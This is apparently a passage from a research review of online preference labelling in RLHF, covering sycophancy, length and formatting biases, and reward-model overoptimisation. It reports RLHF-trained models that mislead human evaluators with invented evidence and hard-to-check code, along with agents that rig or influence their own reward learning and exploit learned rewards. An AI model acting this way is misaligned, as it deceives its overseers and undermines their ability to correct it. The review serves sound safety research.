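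For each of 20 values, the researchers compared a policy trained under rules that emphasised the value with one trained under rules that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. With a neutral judge, the figure was 37.9%. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. The labels kept strengthening the bias even though the judge scored fresh answers throughout training.

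The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect. Twenty values chosen at random moved agreement in both directions, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but not how common it is.

Better instructions can also reduce a judge's bias. Sharma and colleagues put a user's request for truthful answers in front of each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored it. Answers chosen by these scores were less sycophantic than those chosen by the ordinary scores, but both were much more sycophantic than the choices of a perfect judge, which always preferred truthful answers. Given 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic one about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the perfect judge. The perfect judge still chose some sycophantic answers because, for some misconceptions, none of the answers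 was truthful.

People can also learn to judge differently. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare short routes of a delivery vehicle on a grid, in a game whose scoring they knew. The researchers tried to get participants to prefer either the route that collects more points or the route that departs less from the best possible play.

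Showing people the relevant number for each route moved their choices closer to either rule, and the rewards learned from those choices usually produced near-optimal behaviour more often. In practice nobody has these numbers, because calculating them requires the true reward. A more realistic option is to train people. After lessons and practice with feedback, groups of ten people followed both rules more closely than an untrained group. But only training on the rule about best play improved the learned rewards, while training on the points rule gave comparatively poor results.

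The training carried over only partly to a second game with different rules. People trained to count points still did so, but those trained to judge departures from best play behaved no differently from untrained people. The researchers suspect fatigue, and note that untrained people already followed that judging rule fairly closely. Rewording the question helped for some judging rules in some settings.

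This evidence suggests that labellers' standards are partly trainable, though none of it tests whether labellers can learn to ignore length or flattery. In an online loop, it matters whether labellers can apply their training to new kinds of behaviour, because the policy keeps producing kinds that the training did not cover.

### Errors that people miss

A labeller with no liking for length can still leave a reward for it in place. Suppose b is 0, but labellers notice only a share d of the quality that padding destroys. They now score the padded answer 2d below the plain one instead of 2 below. Solving the equations again gives

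weight on length = (1 − d)/2

If labellers miss the damage entirely, they choose at random between a bad answer and a good one, and the weight on length stops at 0.5. A small bias also does more harm, because the threshold at which labellers prefer padding falls from 2/3 to 2d/3.

Wen and colleagues measured how RLHF affects people's ability to notice a language model's errors. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks had known correct answers. They compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. They recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the first task, with three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the second, with ten minutes per question and the option to run the code.

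The reading task used two models, one trained on a reward fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the other on a general reward fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. The programming reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests, to imitate a hurried checker. Its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different students' verdicts.

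| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval after RLHF, points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more correct, if at all. In the reading task, where guessing would give an error rate of 50%, labellers judged the trained models about as accurately as chance under one reward and less accurately under the other. Adding judgements like these to the data would not have corrected the reward models.

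Careless evaluation does not explain the result, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF than before. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

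The trained reading models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model's code became harder to read, so the students relied more on the three to five tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the student's first test.

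The reward stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test a loop with repeated labelling. It used 7-billion-parameter models, and the evaluators judged single outputs under time pressure. Labellers who compare two answers side by side might catch more, especially if one is correct. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern: RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating by 48%, to over 80%. On one of its benchmarks, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common.

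Wen and colleagues list four ways developers could help labellers check the work: breaking a task into parts, generating tests, supplying written criticism, or having two models debate. They observe, however, that most studies of such help did not test it on subtle, misleading errors. Their own evaluators could run the programs, but this was not enough when the evaluators chose the tests themselves. The researchers also tried detecting errors automatically from the model's internal activity. This method had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it was little better than guessing on their models.

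For online preference learning, an aid would have to help labellers judge the current policy better, including by catching errors that have survived earlier rounds of checking. Giving labellers more time or better tests raises d, which makes them more likely to object.

### When the policy can influence the labeller

So far, b has been a fixed property of the labeller. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that can affect what the labeller says. If the agent aims to score well on whatever reward it ends up learning, it can gain by steering the learning towards a reward that is easy to earn.

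They illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as the right goal. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother amounts to choosing banking as the goal. The child would still ask her if doing so reduced the reward by 1 under either goal, since 9 is more than 1.

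Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions for safe learning:

- A process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes.
- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change, so that its experience merely provides evidence about them.

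Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse holds, in terms of expected rewards, if the set of possible environments is large enough. Otherwise, an agent may still be able to manipulate an unriggable process. For example, suppose a coin decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. The agent may first swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of being selected, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

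The proposed remedy defines the reward by what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope can write that reward itself. It gains nothing by tampering if it is instead told to maximise what the person would have written had the agent never been switched on.

The researchers tested this in a small grid where an agent could visit either parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 per move. They took the mother's answer as correct because the default policy was to ask her.

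| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its true reward | True reward with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother for an answer it could predict, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoid asking and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer independent and equally likely | Ask the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
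| Same answer from both, either equally likely | Ask the father and follow the answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Only the last case is uninfluenceable, and there the two agents behaved alike.

This objection applies fully to an agent that plans across the whole learning process. In the usual loop, the policy trains on the current reward model and gets no reward for changing later labels. Even without such planning, training can favour answers that sway people, because those answers win comparisons and the policy learns to repeat them. The risk would grow if developers trained a policy on its success over many rounds of live feedback. If such a policy could raise a labeller's b from 0.3 to 1, perhaps by persuading people that long answers are careful ones, its chance of winning with padding would rise from 25% to 73%.

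Models already change their answers based on information about the user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points. A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic, and the experiment involved no training. But if the people rating answers are also users whose profiles the model can read, the model could learn to give each of them the answers that person prefers.

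A labeller can be wrong and still meet the safety conditions. One with b fixed at 1 can meet them fully, and the policy will still learn to pad. The conditions also allow the policy to affect which behaviour people see, as long as each label is only evidence about a standard that the policy cannot change. Ordinary reward models meet this requirement imperfectly even with honest labellers, because the weights after one round depend on which fault the policy happened to exploit.

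Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Making it unriggable takes careful work in advance, including defining what counts as asking the labeller. That is a problem for online preference learning, which developers use largely because they do not know in advance what will go wrong. Freezing the reward model while the policy trains, and collecting labels from people the policy has had no chance to persuade, would limit the policy's opportunity to influence the labels while still providing labels on new behaviour.

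## Online labels in games and simulated robots

Most experiments with games and simulated robots use a program that labels behaviour by a known score, so flattery and persuasion cannot affect the labels. These experiments therefore test whether fair labels on current behaviour repair a faulty reward, as they do in the quality-and-length example. The early results were encouraging, but those of a later, more direct test were not.

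### Labels at the start or throughout

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without access to the true reward. While labellers compared clips of one to two seconds, the reward model trained on their choices and the policy trained on the latest learned reward. With 700 labels, the robot policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward.

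To test how much the timing of the labels mattered, the researchers also collected all of them at the beginning and then kept the reward model fixed. A program supplied 700 labels for each robot task and about 5,000 for each game. The fixed reward models performed poorly. In Pong, a table tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same sequence of events in extremely long volleys.

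Christiano and colleagues explain that the fixed reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the policy's behaviour changed after labelling stopped. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and rarely scores, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and few won ones. This makes the problem more a gap in the data than a spurious correlation. Avoiding lost points and scoring them are both causal features, but the data contained too few examples of scoring. The experiment is good evidence that labels on current behaviour fill such gaps, but weaker evidence that they remove weight on a spurious feature.

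### Freezing a reward that had worked

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing that in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They used nine Atari games and first trained the policy to imitate recordings of a human player. A full run used 500 initial labels and 6,300 more over 500 rounds, each with 100,000 steps of play.

The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This agent benefited from all 6,800 labels from its first step, but it did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained online. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its reward according to the model kept climbing while its game score collapsed.

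These failures came partly from badly timed rewards. The learned rewards matched the game score closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and Ibarz and colleagues found that agents could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a model gave its reward just before the player picked up a key, an agent could collect that reward repeatedly by stepping towards the key and backing away.

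During online training, performance sometimes dropped temporarily while the model's reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. The researchers found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. They attribute this difference to the corrective labels that online training supplies.

The labels also included ties, which the program assigned when two clips earned equal points. Ties were common in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare, and they should have discouraged the model from basing scores on irrelevant differences. The new agents still exploited the model in both games. The ties covered only what earlier policies had done, so they could not correct the model's scores for other behaviour.

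Online labels from people were less reliable. In Pong and Breakout, labellers prioritised hitting the ball over scoring, so the learned reward sometimes favoured missing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, although the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. Labelling continued throughout training but didn't correct either behaviour, because the labellers' own preferences had caused it.

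### A good policy with a bad reward

The reward models that failed the frozen-reward test had come from successful online runs, so online training had produced a good policy without producing a reward model that could train another.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) followed this up with simulated labels. In Half Cheetah, they kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the original policy trained between batches of labels, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. They learned ten rewards at each setting and trained five new policies on each reward. More training made the original policy run better but made the new policies worse.

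The paper's explanation, still a hypothesis, is that a well-trained policy fills the dataset with examples of fast running, so the labels contain little about the transition from stumbling to running, where a new policy has to begin. The effect did not appear in the paper's small grid tasks.

One of those grids, with two rooms joined by a doorway, shows a related problem more clearly. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policy mostly stays there, so labellers see little of the outer room, where the network may assign high rewards for no reason. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The models made different errors in the outer room, so averaging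 reduced them. It could not have reduced an error that all five shared.

Online labels can therefore keep a policy from exploiting a fault in the reward model without removing the fault. That may be enough for someone who needs only the policy, but it is risky for anyone who plans to reuse the reward model, for example to train a larger policy later. The outcome also depends on the method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their repaired rewards could reliably train new policies from different random seeds.

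### Fifty rounds with a confused reward

In an appendix, Tien and colleagues tested the remedy on a reward that was already confused. They fitted a reward model to their offline recordings and trained a policy on it, as in their main experiments. They then ran 50 rounds of online labelling. In each round they:

1. sampled 10 recordings from the latest policy;
2. labelled every pair made of a new recording and an offline one, and every pair of new recordings;
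3. added these pairs to the existing data;
4. fine-tuned the reward model for 10 epochs (passes through the data) and the policy for 100 iterations.

The reward model's test error stayed very low, while the policy's true reward and success rate stayed poor.

Neither labeller error nor a lack of contrast can explain this. The labels came from the true reward, and the offline recordings included runs by the undisturbed expert, so labellers would have compared any failed attempt with successful ones. If the policy was spinning its arm in all 10 recordings, the data now included many pairs of the kind missing from the original Reacher data.

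Dilution is another possible explanation, since the old pairs stayed in the dataset. The number of new pairs depends on how many offline recordings there were, and the paper uses three sizes of dataset:

| Offline recordings | Offline pairs | New pairs per round | New share after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 445 | 36% | 85% | 97% |
| 120 | 7,140 | 1,245 | 15% | 64% | 90% |
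| 324 | 52,326 | 3,285 | 6% | 39% | 76% |

Even with the largest dataset, new pairs made up most of the data after 16 rounds, so dilution is a poor explanation for a fault that was present from the start and never went away. Dilution could matter more if the policy kept finding new faults. By round 50, the latest round supplied less than 2% of the pairs at all three dataset sizes, so a fault that appeared late would have had little influence during 10 epochs of fine-tuning. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this in their earlier Atari experiments by training only on the latest 3,000 labels.

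### Other explanations for the failure

The reward model started each round from its previous weights, which may have made the confusion harder to remove. It probably learned quickly to score the new recordings lower, but a neural network can do this by lowering its scores only near the speeds in those recordings, without changing how its scores vary with speed elsewhere. Fine-tuning can't be the whole problem, because the successful Atari loops also continued from earlier weights. Those reward models had started with only a few hundred labels, so they had less to unlearn.

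The policy may also have been slow to respond to changes in the reward. If an iteration means one pass through the training software's main loop, the paper's settings give about 1.9 million steps per round for Feeding and Itch Scratching, nearly twice as many as in the policy's original training, but only 40,000 per round for Reacher, or 2 million over the whole experiment. A policy that has settled on spinning its arm may rarely try anything else, so it could keep spinning for some time after spinning is no longer rewarded. Christiano and colleagues gave their robot policies a bonus for varied actions because they expected a changing reward to cause this kind of problem. Training longer in each round may not fix this, given how it affected the learned rewards in Half Cheetah.

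Some causal features are also hard for a network to represent. In Itch Scratching, adding an input that signals when the robot has just scratched cut the estimated gap between the reward's training data and the policy's behaviour from 15.6 to 8.6. The same input had helped the offline policy. Without it, labellers could reject one kind of flailing after another and the network might still not learn what scratching is. This difficulty would convincingly explain a failure in Itch Scratching, but it is a less convincing explanation for one in Reacher, where the reward is little more than a distance the network can work out from its inputs.

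Finally, each correction may have led the policy to a new fault. Something similar happened to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' online baseline, whose performance on the tomato grid rose and fell as correct labels accumulated. The low test error is compatible with this explanation if the test pairs again came from held-out recordings of the noisy expert.

Three measurements would help to separate these explanations:

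- **Accuracy on each round's pairs before refitting** would show whether the policy had found a new fault.
- **Accuracy on the same pairs after refitting** would show whether the reward model had learned from the labels.
- **The success of a fresh policy trained on the final reward** would help to show whether the reward was still wrong or the old policy was stuck.

The appendix describes only one schedule, with 10 recordings, 10 epochs and 100 iterations per round. The researchers always kept the old pairs and continued from the existing reward model and policy. They describe no comparison run with the same number of extra offline labels, or with extra policy training and no new labels, so the result doesn't show whether online labelling helped a little or not at all. They call the experiment a preliminary exploration, and it is stronger evidence that the loop can fail than that it usually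 fails.

### Keeping the policy near the data

An alternative to labelling behaviour outside the reward model's training data is to keep the policy from leaving that data. The penalty that Tien and colleagues tried for this purpose, which only made the behaviour worse, used a discriminator, a network that distinguishes the training data from the behaviour of a policy trained on the learned reward. For a state s and action a, a well-trained discriminator outputs approximately

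D(s, a) = log(q(s, a) / p(s, a))

where p is how often the pair occurs in the training data and q is how often it occurs in the policy's behaviour. The average of D over the policy's behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The researchers then trained policies on

learned reward − λ × D(s, a)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

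The frozen discriminator probably explains the failure. Its q came from an earlier policy, so the penalty stopped measuring the divergence once the new policy behaved differently. In states that neither the data nor the earlier policy had covered, D could take any value. Where D was wrongly negative, subtracting it increased the reward, and a larger λ increased it more.

The drift penalty for language models avoids this weakness because engineers can calculate it exactly from the probabilities that the two models assign to an answer. But even an exact penalty would have had limited value here, because the recordings ranged from expert runs to entirely random ones, so a policy could stay close to the data and still behave badly.

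### Prevention and recovery

The encouraging and discouraging experiments began from very different positions:

| | Robots and games, 2017 | Games, 2018 | Fifty-round test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First behaviour labelled | Untrained policy | Policy imitating a human player | Expert with random actions mixed in |
| Labels before the loop | 175 per robot task, 500 per game | 500 | 780, 7,140 or 52,326 |
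| State of the policy when the loop began | Untrained | Trained mainly by imitation | Fully trained on a faulty reward |
| What labellers compared | Clips of 1–2 seconds | Clips of 1.7 seconds | Whole recordings |
| Labelling during training | Continuous | 500 rounds | 50 rounds |

In the Atari experiments, labelling began before the policy had optimised any learned reward for long. An exploit would first have appeared in a few clips, and labellers could reject it before the policy came to depend on it. In the fifty-round test, the loop had to undo a habit that long training had already established, which may be much harder than preventing one.

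Reacher was also one of the robot tasks in the 2017 experiments, so the results can be roughly compared. In the 2017 experiments, 700 labels collected mostly during training were enough for the policy to come close to one trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues had 52,326 offline pairs for the same arm, and their policy succeeded 10% of the time. Timing is not the only possible cause, because the two studies used different learning algorithms and the earlier one removed the penalty on motor effort from the true reward. Clips may also have helped, because a label on a clip covers only a second or two of movement, whereas with a label on a whole recording the model has to infer which moments decided the comparison.

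Starting the loop at several stages of policy training, with everything else held fixed, would test this explanation directly. Until someone runs this experiment, the older results support labelling from the beginning and give little reason to expect that online labels will correct a policy already trained on a confused reward.

### Planted features since 2025

A cleaner test would plant a known spurious feature in the offline data, run the online loop and measure the reward model's weight on that feature after every round. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran online loops but started from faulty hand-written rewards. Moya and colleagues and Hwang et al. planted spurious features in preference data but did not collect labels on the trained policy's behaviour.

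Adding an online loop to the cube experiment of Hwang et al. might not help on its own. If the larger cube is always red in the scenes where the robot practises, a policy that reaches for red cubes always picks up the larger one. Labellers would approve, and their labels would give the reward model no evidence that size matters rather than colour. The reward model would keep its spurious weight on colour through any number of rounds, and the fault would appear only when the colours changed.

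A robot can change its arm speed but not the colour of a cube. When a spurious feature depends on the surroundings, someone also has to vary them, for example by swapping the cubes' colours in some practice scenes.

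## Repeated labelling of language models

A language model controls most of its own spurious features, unlike a robot, which cannot recolour the cubes it practises on. The model can write longer answers, add bullet points or agree with users more often, so training it on a faulty reward soon produces answers that labellers could mark down.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the whole cycle of labelling and training with a language model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that Bai's team had found that reward models scored the best answers unreliably, and blamed a shortage of data on such answers. The team therefore collected fresh human feedback on the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model, and trained the policy again from its original starting point. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative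 RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes periodic retraining as the state of the art, though its examples, which include Llama 2 and Gemini, date from 2022 and 2023.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues tested the cycle with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Its scores also served as the true reward. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models used to train it had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs.

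In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of tasks for testing such methods. The simulated labeller picked the better answer, a new reward model learned from the labels, and the policy trained on its scores for 6,000 steps. Nearly all configurations ran with eight random seeds. The researchers varied what each round inherited from earlier ones:

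| Inherited from earlier rounds | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Newest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all pairs | Keeping all pairs worked best |
| Reward models | Newest only, the average or lowest score of all models, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small models, but the average and lowest scores improved with larger ones |
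| Policy | The original, the latest, or a blend | Restarting from the original was the most reliable |

In the first round, the true reward collapsed as training continued, falling below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the versions that restarted the policy kept a positive true reward even at that divergence. Improvements shrank after the third round, and every version still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth.

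The number of labels cannot explain all of this. A version that trained its reward model on only the newest 1,000 pairs avoided the collapse with no more data than in the first round, so labelling the current policy's behaviour must have helped. Keeping all pairs helped further, but by the fourth round there were 4,000 of them. Wolf and colleagues did not compare this with 4,000 labels on the original policy's answers, so some of the extra benefit may come from quantity alone.

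The old pairs may also have included differences in length that the new pairs lacked, because a policy that pads every answer produces answers of about the same length.

The experiment measured overall reward and did not track length or any other spurious feature. It also counted the simulated labeller's own biases as part of the true reward. If that labeller favoured long answers, a policy that learned to pad its answers would have appeared to improve.

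### Continuing the policy or starting again

The clearest failures came from policies that continued training from one round to the next. Two versions sampled preference pairs from all rounds in the same way, but one restarted the policy each round and the other continued from the latest policy. The restarted version improved in every round, while the continued version overoptimised again in the second round and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

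The blended version started each round from

(1 − η) × (previous round's starting policy) + η × (previous round's trained policy)

where η sets how much of the latest training to keep. It improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but it did not rescue the runs that had overoptimised most.

The quality-and-length example shows why continuing is risky. Suppose the original policy pads half its answers, the drift penalty has β = 1, and the penalty in each round applies to drift from that round's starting policy. A round on the faulty reward multiplies the odds of padding by about 7.4, and a round on the corrected reward divides them by the same factor.

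| Faulty rounds before the correction | Padded answers when the correction arrives | After one corrected round, continuing | After one corrected round, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 98% | 12% |

A continued policy needs one corrected round to undo each faulty one, while a restarted policy needs only one corrected round in total.

These figures assume that training always finds the best policy. In practice, reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy sometimes produces. After three faulty rounds, a batch of 256 answers has a 53% chance of containing no unpadded answer. Wolf and colleagues likewise attribute the continued policies' failure to a loss of variety in their answers. This loss was probably the main obstacle in their experiment, because the drift penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001).

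The case for giving a behaviour low ratings early therefore applies mostly when the same policy keeps training. A late correction can still work if training restarts with a new policy, which hasn't learned the behaviour. Tien and colleagues kept training the same policy throughout their fifty-round robot test, so the test might have failed even if the labels had repaired the reward.

Restarting the policy discards whatever it had learned, including useful behaviour, and limits how far later rounds can build on earlier ones. It also requires a reward model that still scores ordinary answers correctly, which is another reason to keep the old pairs.

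### How long to wait between rounds

Wolf and colleagues did not vary the number of labels per round or the amount of training between rounds, so their results do not show which schedule is best.

Suppose the same policy continues training from round to round and pads 1% of its answers at the start. Every 1,000 training steps on the faulty reward multiply the odds of padding by 7.4 (an invented rate). Labellers compare pairs of answers from the current policy, so they can directly compare a padded answer with a plain one only when a pair contains one of each.

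| Training steps since the last labels | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers padded | 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Contrasting pairs per 100 | 2 | 13 | 46 | 32 | 6 | 1 | 0.1 |

Labelling 100 pairs after 1,000 training steps yields about 13 contrasts. Labelling 600 pairs after 6,000 steps yields fewer than one, although both schedules label one pair for every ten steps.

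Thirteen contrasts are enough to stop the padding here. With the old pairs keeping the sum of the weights at 2, padding is no longer worthwhile once the weight on length falls below 0.5. This happens if fewer than half of the contrasting labels favour the padded answer. Fair labellers choose that answer only 12% of the time, so the chance that most of the 13 labels favour it is below one in a thousand.

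Very short intervals would waste labels too, since at the start only 2 pairs in 100 show the contrast. Developers can't know in advance how fast a habit will spread, but they can easily count words or bullet points every few hundred steps and ask for labels when a count starts to climb. If a long delay is unavoidable, they can preserve the contrast by comparing current answers with stored answers from the original policy.

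### Fresh answers scored by an unchanged reward model

Frequent sampling only helps if the labels can change the scores. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied the case where the labels cannot change them.

They first removed every preference pair containing bold text or lists from a public dataset. They then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except for formatting, with the formatted answer always marked as better, and tested the trained reward model on 200 new pairs that also differed only in formatting. Without the added pairs, the model preferred the bold version 57.5% of the time. Adding bold pairs equal to 0.7% of the original data, at most about 500 pairs, raised this to 88%. The same proportion of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

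So few pairs could have this effect because they were the model's only evidence about formatting, and nothing except formatting could explain their labels. If the labels had been assigned by coin flip, the same pairs would have amounted to ties, and the model would have learned to ignore formatting.

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies using a reward model with both biases (0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs). One policy learned by offline DPO from answers that the original model had written to 60,000 prompts. Another learned by iterative DPO in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with the latest policy writing the answers for each round. The same fixed reward model labelled all the answers. The final iterative policy used much more bold text and many more lists than the offline one. After its first round, it was already about as biased as the offline policy was after all 60,000 prompts.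 A policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also became more biased than the offline policy.

Zhang and colleagues explain that changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content, and that online methods keep exploring until they find what scores well. Two details of the set-up probably added to the effect.

The iterative version measured drift from the latest policy, not the original. If π₀ is the original policy and r the fixed reward, the ideal policy after n rounds is

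πₙ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(n × r(x, y)/β)

Three rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with a third of the drift penalty. If bold text adds 0.5 to the score and β is 1, the odds of bold text rise by a factor of 1.6 after one round and 4.5 after three. The PPO run's drift penalty also started lower, at 0.01 compared with 0.1 for DPO, which may explain part of its extra bias.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a simple policy that predicts a number with random noise. After t rounds, the policy's distance from the highest-reward answer is β/(β + 2tσ²) of its original value, where σ² is the variance of the original noise. With β = 1 and σ² = 0.5, half the distance remains after one round and a quarter after three. The paper presents this as an argument for online training, but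 the argument holds only if the reward is right, because a policy trained on a wrong reward approaches the wrong answer at the same rate.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled five answers and made a training pair from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. If 5% of answers contain bold text, 23% of these sets of five include both bold and plain answers. The figure rises to 67% if 20% of answers contain bold text, and to 94% if half do. As bold text spreads, more of the pairs can therefore teach the policy to use it. The offline policy didn't get more of these pairs during training, because all its answers came from the original model.

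Replacing the frozen reward model with a live labeller would not necessarily have helped. On pairs that differed only in formatting, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, about as often as the deliberately biased reward model. People may share some of this preference for formatting. In votes on Chatbot Arena, 39% of preferred answers contained lists, compared with 32% of rejected ones, although the preferred answers may also have been better in other ways.

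Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that scores format separately from quality, although someone must first specify which format to score. It reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on other comparisons.

### When retraining does not correct the error

Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining can fail even when the labeller is right. An ordinary policy maximises its current score and ignores how its answers will change the reward model once they enter the training data. In the resulting failure, which they call alignment collapse, the policy's answers exploit an error in the reward model, and retraining on those answers reinforces the error.

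Correct labels can reinforce an error, for example when the reward model cannot represent what people want. Suppose people like longer answers up to a point and dislike them beyond it, but the model has to apply the same weight to length however long the answer is. While answers are short, correct labels make the weight positive, and the policy lengthens its answers until they are too long. Labels on these answers make the weight negative, and the policy then makes its answers too short. Each update fits the answers that were just labelled but wrongly predicts which of the next ones people will prefer.

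The paper's small experiment has a similar problem. The true reward was a sharp peak in a ten-dimensional space, and the reward model was a small network. The ordinary loop moved towards the peak and then drifted away. Giving the network more capacity improved the result substantially, so the failure is more evidence about reward models too small for their task than about retraining in general. The loop also trained on only the latest 50 samples (ten rounds' worth), whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every pair.

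The proposed fix adds a term to the policy's reward. In the simplest case, where labels are numerical scores, the term is

−γ × (current score − true value) × (sensitivity of the score to the reward model's weights)²

where γ sets its strength. It lowers the reward for overrated answers, especially those whose scores would change most after retraining. Since the true value is unknown in practice, the researchers estimate the error from how the score changed when the reward model was last updated. If a padded answer's score has just fallen from 2 to 1.5, the labels are probably still correcting it, so the policy should trust it even less than 1.5 suggests.

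In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, the version using this estimate won 54.6% of non-tied comparisons against the ordinary loop. A version that consulted the labeller directly won 63.2%. Another language model supplied the preference labels, and only the last layer of the reward model was trainable, which again limited its capacity. A third model judged the answers, and the test did not measure whether a particular error had gone away.

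The fix makes the policy take future labels into account, which Armstrong and colleagues treat as a danger. The two positions are compatible because Gauthier and colleagues assume a fixed true value that the policy cannot change, so a policy that anticipates the labels is anticipating accurate corrections. If the policy could persuade the labeller, taking future labels into account would give it an incentive to do so.

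### What the comparisons measured

Many studies report that online training beats offline training. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) object in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that most of these studies tested DPO or close relatives, so the results may reflect weaknesses of those methods rather than of fixed data. A more basic problem for studying spurious features is that an overall win rate does not show why one policy beat another.

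For example, the same paper's new offline method and ordinary DPO both won about 14.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Adjusting for answer length revealed a difference between them, with the new method winning 20.3% and DPO 16.7%.

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test of fresh answers against reused data. In one version, the current model wrote 16 new answers to each prompt before each round, and the answer that a fixed reward model scored highest became the preferred one. In the other, the preference pairs stayed the same and only the model used to measure drift changed. The version with fresh answers won 52.4% of comparisons after one round and 54.1% after two. The advantage is small, and some of it may come from picking the best of many answers rather than from using fresh ones.

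The reward model that chose the training answers also picked the winners in the test. If it gave answers higher scores for being long, a policy that learned to write long answers would have won more often, so the test could not have exposed a fault in the reward.

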